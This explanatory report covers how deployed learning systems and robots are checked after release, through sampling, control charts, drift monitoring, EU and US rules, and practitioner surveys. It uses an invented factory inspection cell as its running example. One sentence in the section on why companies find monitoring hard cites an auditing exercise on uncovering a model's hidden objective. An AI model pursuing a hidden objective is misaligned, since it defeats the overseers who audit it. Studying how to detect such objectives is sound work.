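# Quality control and oversight of deployed AI and robots: what the mechanisms can verify

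## Deployed learning systems and the ways they are checked

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots, driverless cars and the cameras that inspect parts in factories are all learning systems, whether or not the model keeps changing in use. Companies test these systems before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that most of this testing happens in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. So companies and regulators keep checking the systems after release. They inspect samples, cap speeds, set alarms, keep records, pay people to watch, and investigate when something breaks. Most of these methods are older than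 machine learning. Engineers developed them for products like bullets, and they work for bullets because of facts that don't hold for learning systems.

### Quality control for ordinary products

Quality control starts from a specification, a statement of what the product must do or be that is precise enough to check against. For a steel pin, that can be a drawing with an upper and a lower limit on the diameter. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, gives an example with limits of 8 and 20 and a process with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The limits are just far enough apart to fit six standard deviations, but the average is too close to the upper one. The handbook's index for this, the distance from the average to the nearer limit divided by three standard deviations, is 0.67, and the target is at least 1. The engineer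 can correct this by lowering the average to 14, midway between the limits.

Measuring every item is slow, and some tests destroy the item. The US military had this problem with bullets in the Second World War: test them all and none remain to ship. It turned to acceptance sampling, which the statisticians H.F. Dodge and H.G. Romig popularised. An inspector draws $n$ items at random from a lot and rejects the lot if more than $c$ of them are defective. If a share $p$ of a large lot is defective, the chance that the lot passes is

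$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d} p^d (1-p)^{n-d}.$$

If an inspector draws 52 items and accepts the lot when no more than 3 are defective, a lot that is 2% defective passes 98% of the time, and a lot that is 10% defective passes 22% of the time. This sampling estimates the lot's quality poorly, but NIST states that estimation isn't the main purpose. The inspector only has to decide whether to accept the lot.

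A factory uses a control chart to track the process instead of the lot. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched one in a 1924 memorandum. The operator plots a measurement at intervals and draws limits on either side of the average, usually three standard deviations away, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?* If the measurements follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts 0.27% of the points outside the limits. This is the chart's false alarm rate, the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and it amounts to one needless investigation in about 370 points. A process whose points all fall inside the limits can still be bad, because "in control" only means predictable. For example, a machine that consistently produces 10% scrap is in control. When bad items reach customers, the maker traces the lot numbers and recalls the items.

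These checks work for pins because the drawing completely defines a good pin and a gauge shows whether a given pin is good. It also helps that a pin stays the same after it passes, wherever the customer puts it.

### A factory cell with a camera

Now take a cell on a factory floor where a robot arm picks cast metal parts off a belt and holds each one under a camera. A camera model gives the picture a score for how unlike a good part it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the arm drops the part in the reject bin, and otherwise the part goes into a box for the customer. The company fitted the model to pictures of good parts only, which is common practice, because defective parts are scarce. A separate safety controller slows the arm whenever somebody opens the gate. One operator looks after this cell and five others. (The cell is invented. The studies of camera models below are real.)

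Any list of casting defects that engineers write, such as cracks, pits and missing holes, will leave something out. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) note that most recent research datasets contain four or five types of defect, while a real line might have more than 20. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe the same problem in specifying how a car should recognise a pedestrian. Rules capture such a category only in part, and people need examples for the rest. But Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples can't replace a specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite range of inputs, while a training set is incomplete and not even guaranteed to be representative.

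Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how the gap affects software checks under ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for cars, as it then stood. They weighted each checking method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods are unusable. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, nearly all the testing methods can still be used, but three quarters of the verification methods cannot.

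The company can still specify something narrower, for instance that the model may let through at most 2% of defective parts. Baitieva and colleagues scored models this way because a missed defect costs a factory far more than a discarded good part. The usual score in this field is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. On a set of real production images, a detector called PatchCore reached an AUROC of 88%, but when its threshold was set to let through 2% of the defective parts, it passed only 16.5% of the good ones.

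Failures can also go unnoticed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a learning system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions get worse. A jammed arm is obvious, but a cracked casting that the model passed looks the same in the cell's records as a good one. To tell them apart, the factory needs labels, the right answers against which it can score the model's outputs, and nobody produces these during normal operation. Without them, a control chart can track the motor temperature or the share of parts rejected, but not the share of judgements that are wrong.

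The model's behaviour also depends on inputs that nobody listed. In acceptance sampling, the inspector draws the sample from the lot being judged. A company's test pictures, however, show last year's castings under last year's lamps, and the company cannot draw a random sample of the pictures the model will process next spring.

### Frozen, updated and continually learning models

A frozen model does not change after release. Developers replace or refit a periodically updated model from time to time, and it stays frozen between updates. A model that learns in use changes as data comes in, so the version in service may differ from the one that was tested.

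Even a frozen model's error rate changes under drift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Baitieva and colleagues tested eight detectors on pictures to which they had added noise, blur, shadows and changes of colour or perspective. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than chance. Those disturbances were artificial and perhaps harsher than any on a shop floor. On photographs of aero-engine blades with real changes of lighting, background and camera angle, PatchCore lost less than two points, though another detector, GLASS, lost 17. The effect of drift therefore depends heavily on the model, and a buyer can't predict it from the headline score.

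Comparisons between datasets make drift look even larger, but they also reflect other differences. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, cite PatchCore's scores of 99.1% on an older benchmark and 71.0% on the engine blades, and warn that the gap mixes drift with different objects, different defects and greater overall difficulty. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. Its dataset, distributed by the software company MVTec, covers eight inspection tasks and includes test pictures of the same scenes under regular and varied lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports one detector's results separately for each lighting condition. The AUROC fell by 5.07 points under one change of lighting and by 0.24 under another. These figures are rough because there were only 4 to 12 good parts per task and condition, but lighting is the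 most likely cause of the drops, since the model and the scenes stayed the same.

(AUROC measures only the ranking, and the cell's threshold stays where it is. If a dusty lens raises every score by the same amount, the ranking survives intact and the arm starts throwing good parts away. The error rate can move when the AUROC hasn't.)

Inspection of used parts provides an example of the other half of the definition, a change in what the right answer is. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a model that judges whether worn components are fit for reuse. In the training data, certain surface features were associated with defects, but one slightly worn casting in the test set had the same sort of irregularity and was still acceptable.

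Updating the model is the natural response, but it can introduce new errors. Some factories regularly refit their inspection models on recent production data. When the system itself labels the hard cases, some labels are likely to be wrong, according to *Trimming the Risk* (2024), and the next version then learns from those errors. Even a light correction that leaves the model's weights unchanged can alter the system's verdicts, so it needs testing. Han and colleagues adjust a detector to a new lot in this way, using at most eight pictures of parts known to be good. On the two benchmarks with engineered changes of conditions, this raised the AUROC of seven detectors by 13.8 points on average. On two benchmarks without such changes, the effects were small and mixed, and some detectors got slightly worse.

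According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), verification of a model that learns in use must either account for future changes in the learner or be repeated as the learner changes. For example, the *InCLAD* (2026) benchmark for industrial inspection gives a model one component after another to check for anomalies, and the definition of a normal part keeps changing. A tester has to check both how the model does on the new component and whether it still works on the old ones.

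### The mechanisms

In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. For the cell, an assessor would compare the design, the risk analysis and the test reports with the rules. The result holds for the version the assessor examined.

Under change control, the company records and tests each later change to the system and has a named person approve it. In a change control plan, the company and the regulator agree in advance which updates may go ahead without new approval and how the company will test each one.

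A runtime limit restricts a system's speed, force, position or permitted actions through a mechanism separate from the learned model. The cell's safety controller is a simple example. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complex one, in which control passes from the learned controller to a verified backup when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

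A monitor is software that tracks a measured quantity during operation and raises an alarm when the quantity crosses a threshold. In the cell, that quantity could be the average score. Baitieva and colleagues observe that most of the detectors they tried could detect drift, which makes sense, since a new lamp can make every part look unusual. A run of bad castings can do the same, so the operator can't tell the cause from the alarm alone.

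For each part, the system logs the picture, score, threshold, model version and the arm's action. Without the version number, an investigator can't link a week of poor results to a model update.

In human supervision, a person watches the system and can stop or overrule it. The operator has to notice a problem in time, and Rao and colleagues cite the worry that people can't keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

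In sampled review, inspectors re-examine a random selection of parts the model has already judged, both those it rejected and those it passed for shipment. This gives the factory labels, but they are imperfect. Baitieva and colleagues cite a miss rate of up to 25% by human inspectors for certain defect types.

In an audit, people other than those who run a system examine it or its records against stated criteria. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers usually have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model. The criteria matter as much as the access. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias after comparing its false positive rates between groups. The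 developer answered that the tool was fair by a different standard.

Incident reports about failures go to the maker, a regulator or a public database. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report, so a short list of incidents may reflect underreporting rather than few failures.

A company can often recall a learned model quickly by going back to an earlier version. The castings that the model wrongly passed are harder to recall because they are already in other people's machines, and the company needs its logs to find them.

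Where the law obliges a maker to go on collecting and reviewing evidence after sale, that duty goes by the name of post-market monitoring.

### Four kinds of claim

Verifying a system means showing with evidence that a stated claim about it is true, so it matters which claim is being checked.

"The company tested version 12 on 2,000 pictures before installing it" is a claim that somebody followed a procedure, and records and witnesses can settle it. Much safety certification checks claims of this kind. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 rests on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it focuses on rigour instead of measuring the error rate. They doubt that this inference holds for learned models unless the lack of a specification and the models' uninterpretability are addressed first.

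"With the gate open, the arm never moved faster than 250 millimetres a second" is a claim that a fixed limit held. Engineers can verify it from the safety controller's design and the speed records, provided the sensors work. This check doesn't involve the camera model, so they don't need to understand that model, but they also learn nothing about the castings.

The claim "In March the model passed 3 of every 100 defective castings" describes how often the system erred in a past period. Estimating that rate requires labels for a representative sample of parts, and the estimate has a margin of error.

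Good test scores don't establish a claim such as "The model will miss no more than 3 in 100 after we switch to the new foundry", because it concerns conditions not yet seen. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about whole machines, that a strong benchmark result for one model does not show that the complete system will behave correctly, or fail safely, in an unforeseen environment. To apply the March results to the new foundry, the company has to assume that the new castings resemble the old ones in every respect the model is sensitive to, and usually nobody has a list of those. The company can test the model on the first batch to arrive, but this only gives the error rate for that batch.

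## What laws and standards require once a system is in use

Regulators require a company with a learning system to keep records, fit a stop button, train staff, monitor the system and report harm. They seldom require the company to prove how the system will behave, and an inspector can check most of the required measures without finding out how often the system is wrong. The European Union's AI Act contains many such duties, though most do not apply yet.

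### The AI Act's duties

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, under which an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs third-party assessment or a safety component of one. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work, such as a factory that buys a camera system.

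The camera model that sorts castings in the invented cell would probably not be high-risk. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component. Its preamble excludes from "safety function" any system meant solely for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". If the company also replaced the gate switch with a second model that spots people near the arm and slows the arm down, that model would have a safety function, and the rules would treat it very differently.

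*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article specifies no fields, not even the model version. An inspector can check that the logs exist and cover the right events, but can't calculate an error rate from them without labels showing which outputs were correct.

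*Article 14* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and bring it to a safe halt. An assessor can check the halt against a fixed limit by pressing the stop button and timing it. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but inspecting the machine cannot show whether a tired operator is aware of this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes how hard this requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the invented factory, for instance, the managers decided that one operator would look after six cells, and the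 provider had no say in it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

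Article 26 also comes close to addressing drift. A deployer that controls the inputs must ensure that they are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The article doesn't specify how to measure this, and a factory that has never seen the training images can't easily compare them with its own. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs needed to investigate a fault found after a year may therefore no longer exist.

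### Monitoring and incident reports

Post-market monitoring comes closer than the other duties to checking how a system behaves. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. These include accuracy, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level, which the provider declares in the instructions.

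Article 72 sets no maximum error rate, no sample size and no source of labels. One provider might collect complaints and uptime figures. Another might run a sampled review every month, and only that provider would have an estimate of how often its system erred. (New York City's law on audits of hiring tools is unusual in specifying figures that the auditor must calculate.)

The 2026 amendment kept the core of this duty but dropped the requirement that the Commission adopt a harmonised template for the monitoring plan through a legal act. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council said the change would give providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations. It may also make figures harder to compare across providers.

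Serious incidents have a separate procedure. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Industry critics complain that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for reporting an incident, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer learns of it. The provider has 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 after a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It must report sooner if it has already established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

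The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Refitting the model is the obvious way to repair a learning system, but it can remove the evidence unless the provider has kept the old version. A model that learns in use keeps changing, so its provider would presumably have to freeze it. These rules don't help with errors that nobody notices, because the reporting period never begins.

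### Why most of these duties are still in the future

The rules on logging, oversight and deployers were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council mainly cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, and said that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without justification.

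The missing standards matter because the Act's wording is general. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate. Member states had until August 2025 to designate the authorities. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum in summer 2026, lists only five countries that had notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision.

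Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duties probably cover few, if any, systems before then. The Commission's deadline for guidance on Article 73 was August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a draft that September, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final version was still not out the following summer.

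Many systems will escape the rules even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A factory could therefore buy a new machine in 2029 whose learned safety component never had to meet them. The amendment doesn't explain whether refitting a model on new data counts as a significant change in design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

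### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

Factory robots also come under a separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories need a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. A European Parliament summary lists four categories of familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts, and two that involve machine learning. These two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...", and systems with the same behaviour that are embedded in machines.

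The camera model that sorts castings is again outside the category, because it ensures no safety function. The person detector is harder to classify. If its maker trained it last year and froze it before delivery, it is unclear whether it has self-evolving behaviour.

In ordinary English the answer would seem to be no, since a frozen model doesn't evolve. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broader reading, on which the Regulation looks at a system's capabilities and not solely at when it learned. Models trained before deployment could then fall within the category. By Intertek's own account, the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, so the narrow reading would leave most of them out. (Intertek sells assessments and would gain from the broad reading, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the reading wrong.)

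The safety argument also favours the broad reading. Freezing a person detector doesn't supply the complete specification that Salay and Czarnecki found missing. An outside assessor can also learn more from testing a frozen model, because the tested version is the one that will run. The narrow reading would require outside assessment only for the models whose test results go out of date soonest.

Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) explain how assessors should handle these categories but don't define the disputed phrase. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, which won't be legally binding. Its first four chapters, on topics such as seat restraints and vibration, came out in October 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation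 (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a trade firm. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full agreement among its editors that month.

The notified bodies have decided that, for embedded systems, they will assess only the self-evolving part of a machine and leave the rest to its maker. In the cell, they would examine the person detector but not the arm, the gripper or how the parts work together. Their certificate therefore can't establish that the whole machine is safe. A type-examination certificate can be valid for up to five years.

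Under the Machinery Regulation, self-evolving control systems must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which engineers can enforce with a runtime limit. The systems must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must be able to correct the machine at any time. These rules don't specify how often a person detector may miss someone.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, but for those in Section B it mostly works through the product's own law. Its articles on logging and oversight therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring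 and incident reports, but need not reflect Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, a machine with a learned safety component may need third-party assessment before these AI requirements exist. The dispute over frozen models will still matter after that, because the new requirements will cover only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment. If the rules are interpreted as exempting a frozen model from third-party assessment, the model could also be exempt from the AI requirements.

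### Standards for industrial robots

Laws like these leave most technical detail to standards. The main one for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, which published a new edition in two parts in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker ships it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces, the fences and the people nearby. The standard is for industrial settings and excludes medical, military and consumer robots, among others.

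The new edition includes rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which ISO had previously published separately. One of them is a formula for the distance a moving robot must keep from a person. Most of the edition's tests concern fixed limits. An engineer can measure how far the arm travels after a stop command, or how hard it presses on a sensor, without knowing how the model chooses which part to pick up.

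Robots that balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids, don't fit this approach well. A fixed arm's brakes hold it still when it loses power, but a robot that needs power to stay upright may fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. ISO's draft standard 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots of this type, whether legged or wheeled. In 2025 it was a working draft that had yet to go through the committee ballot and the wider vote of national standards bodies.

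### Medical devices and planned updates

Robot standards barely address what happens when a maker retrains a model, but US medical device law covers this directly. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a change control plan along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. For example, a plan for a program that flags suspected bleeding on head scans might cover retraining it later on scans from additional brands of scanner.

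1. The maker describes the planned changes in its application to the FDA. "Refit on scans from these two brands" is specific enough to review, while "improve the model" is not.
2. It adds a protocol that covers where the new data will come from, how the maker will refit the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach hospitals. The maker might promise, for example, that the new version will miss no more bleeds than the old one on a set of scans kept out of training.
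3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it approves both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. The maker collects the data, refits the model and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the maker documents the result and releases the update without a new application. If it fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

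Any change outside the plan goes back to the usual procedure, in which the maker has to determine whether it needs a new application.

This is a stronger check than a log or a training certificate because the maker must set a pass mark before seeing the result. The FDA can verify that the maker followed the protocol and that the new version reached a given score on a given set of scans. It can't yet verify how the version will perform next year at a hospital with different patients, which is still a prediction. The test scans can also go out of date unless the protocol provides for refreshing them.

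EU law has a looser counterpart in the AI Act, which counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it also affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Updates planned in that assessment therefore do not count. Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, so the Act will apply directly to high-risk ones from August 2028. Under Article 73, however, their makers will have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

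The FDA has acknowledged that performance after release is an open problem. In September 2025 it requested public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources people rely on, what should trigger further evaluation, and how hospitals and makers respond when performance declines. The request created no new duties.

In February 2026, following a decision two years earlier, the FDA's binding quality rules for device makers began to incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage quality. The standard requires companies to handle complaints, gather feedback and correct problems. It applies to scalpels as much as to software, and it does not specify how the maker of a learned model should estimate the model's error rate in use.

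### Vehicles

American regulators do not approve cars before sale, so they rely more on oversight afterwards. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order applies if a driverless system, or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes, while many lesser crashes of driverless systems go into monthly reports.

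These reports describe how vehicles behaved on real roads, and few of the rules above produce that kind of information. But the order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so the number of crashes alone is not enough to calculate a crash rate.

The United Nations also sets vehicle rules, which many countries outside the US apply when they approve new models. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It requires a recorder that shows when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. The maker must also have a process for monitoring safety incidents after sale and must report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. In January 2026, a UN working party completed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. The draft combines an audit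 of the maker's safety management with tests, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Its third edition appeared in 2023. The developer has to state its claims, support them and answer a long list of possible objections, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and sound. The standard does not prescribe any particular test or set a maximum crash rate.

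The standard also calls for developers to keep testing the argument after release by tying measurements to its claims. Suppose a safety case depends on the claim that the car detects pedestrians at night in time to brake. The developer sets a threshold for late detections and counts them on the road. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer must revise the argument or the car. This works only if the developer learns of late detections, including those the car's own software missed.

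## What companies do: surveys and reviews of monitoring practice

The laws and standards above mostly leave companies to choose what they measure once a system is in use, and companies rarely publish what they chose. Outsiders therefore depend on surveys, workshops and interviews with the people who do the work, and on the websites of firms that sell monitoring tools. These sources suggest that companies keep better track of whether a system is running, and whether its inputs and outputs have changed, than of whether its answers are right. They contain very little evidence that the monitoring works.

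### What there is to monitor

NIST held three online workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues report that 33 federal experts attended one, 26 invited outside experts attended another, and 157 people attended the third, including model developers, companies that use models, and academics. They also give a total of over 250, although these figures add up to 216. They combined the participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories.

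Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers downstream effects, such as whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

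A factory could do well in five of these and still not know how many cracked castings it ships. Measuring that is part of functionality monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list the shortage of good labels as one of the barriers to it.

Naveed and colleagues' review of November 2026 covers 94 sources on monitoring in live use, 37 of them academic publications and 57 "gray literature", mostly vendors' websites and preprints. It divides the system itself into five layers. In the invented casting cell, the preprocessing layer would be the program that crops each picture, and the inference layer would be the camera model that scores it. The serving infrastructure is the computer and network they run on. The application and business layer is whatever happens as a result, including the reject bin and the customer's complaints. The fifth layer, called agentic, covers systems that plan and use tools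 over many steps.

None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Systems not built on generative AI, such as casting cells, have no agentic layer, so they have at most four layers to monitor. Most sources concentrate on the inference layer, often alone or with preprocessing.

A fault in one layer often shows up in another. If the cropping program starts cutting off the edge of each picture, for example, the model's scores will shift, and a monitor that tracks only the scores can't show why. Finding the cause of a fault across several components was the most commonly reported difficulty in the review, mentioned by 31 sources.

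Coverage of drift is also uneven. Many sources discuss monitoring for changes in the inputs or outputs, but only two discuss monitoring for changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Only one source deals with models that run on the device itself, as a robot's model often does.

### From threshold to repair

Naveed and colleagues also split monitoring into six stages. Suppose the company monitors the average score in the casting cell.

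1. *Define*: an engineer chooses the average score as the quantity to track, last month's scores as the baseline, and a threshold for raising an alarm.
2. *Observe*: software records the score of every part.
3. *Detect*: a program compares the latest hour with the baseline. Other systems use statistical tests for drift or, for chatbots, a second language model that grades the first one's answers.
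4. *Notify*: the operator gets a message, or a chart on a dashboard turns red.
5. *Analyze*: somebody works out whether the cause is a dusty lens, a new lamp or a bad batch of castings.
6. *Respond*: somebody cleans the lens, stops the line or goes back to an earlier model.

Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the work in the first and fifth stages, which largely determine whether the other stages are useful. If the engineer sets the threshold too low, the operator gets so many needless alarms that the real ones are easy to ignore. If nobody has time to investigate, the system only records the factory's problems.

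The automatic responses in the review are mainly retraining and guardrails that block unacceptable output. Neither would remove dust from a lens, and retraining could make the problem worse, since a model retrained on pictures taken through a dusty lens may come to treat the dust as normal.

### What teams record

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked teams to walk through real incidents and explain what information they had used. They held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industrial technology. They then rated the teams based on the participants' own accounts. Four of the seven were "early", which meant mostly manual work and basic tracking that the team rarely acted on. Only one, in financial technology, was advanced.

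Six of the seven teams kept summary figures on the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it flagged, and five kept them on the inputs. Four tracked outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses.

The industrial team is the closest match to a factory cell. It had four members, worked at a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and was one of the "early" teams. It tracked the model's speed, the system's actions and their outcomes, and it kept a written description of the model. It was the only team for which Leest and colleagues list no summary figures on predictions. One team can't represent an industry, and some things may not have come up in a session of about an hour.

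Even the teams that tracked outcomes had trouble learning from them. One participant described the difficulty of linking a change in the model to business figures that are "only observed all the way at the end", by which time much else has changed. Three teams, including the industrial one, had a more basic problem because the system's own actions removed the evidence. In the casting cell, a rejected part goes back to the furnace, so nobody learns whether it would have held.

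Larger surveys give less detail about any one team. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the tools were too complicated or didn't suit their case. They complained about setting up the tools, choosing thresholds, the extra workload and the number of alerts.

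In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they had encountered problems in systems already in use, such as worse predictions, slow responses and security violations. The other 30% may include teams that missed failures because they monitored badly, and the survey can't distinguish them from teams whose systems worked.

The respondents weren't a random sample either. Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 of them through LinkedIn and X, mainly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. About a third lived in Pakistan, and just over half had three years' experience or less. Leest and colleagues found their participants through LinkedIn, online communities for machine-learning engineers and their own contacts. Neither group gives a response rate.

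People who answer a message about monitoring probably care about it more than most, so ordinary practice may well be worse than these studies suggest. This is consistent with an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, in which most of the models in use had no monitoring.

### Why companies find it hard

Participants in NIST's workshops gave several reasons, beginning with a lack of trusted methods. One told Rao and colleagues that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another didn't know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Standards would help only partly, because the right measure depends on the use. For example, the share of defective parts that get through is a sensible measure for castings but doesn't apply to a chatbot that drafts emails. One participant said that these differences kept their organisation from building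 common monitoring tools.

Companies also see only their own part of the supply chain. A developer that sells access to a model doesn't know what customers do with it unless the customers monitor their own use and share what they find. They may be unable to share it, since activity logs can contain personal data. Customers, in turn, seldom see the training data, which can matter a great deal. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. Some systems aren't monitored at all, because employees use AI services through personal accounts without their employer's knowledge.

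Cost is another obstacle to monitoring. It takes computing power, storage and staff who understand the system, and it is more expensive when a person has to check the results. Participants said that customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it as an extra feature, and that competition rewards companies for moving fast. Publishing the results can also expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets.

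Rao and colleagues didn't poll the participants, so how common each of these problems is remains unknown. They worked from notes and shared documents instead of recordings, and the participants had either accepted an invitation or belonged to a group already interested in the subject. The workshops focused on generative AI, so factories and robots got little attention. The list shows that informed people run into these difficulties, but it can't be used to rank them.

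Tool-makers seem to prefer problems that software can solve, based on a rough comparison of the difficulties people report and the help tool-makers offer in the review by Naveed and colleagues. Nine of the review's sources mention the difficulty of measuring drift or telling it from normal variation, and 18 offer some help with it. Nine mention the lack of monitoring standards, but only two offer help with that. Ten report difficulty linking a model's performance to business results, and three address it.

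### Evidence that the monitors work

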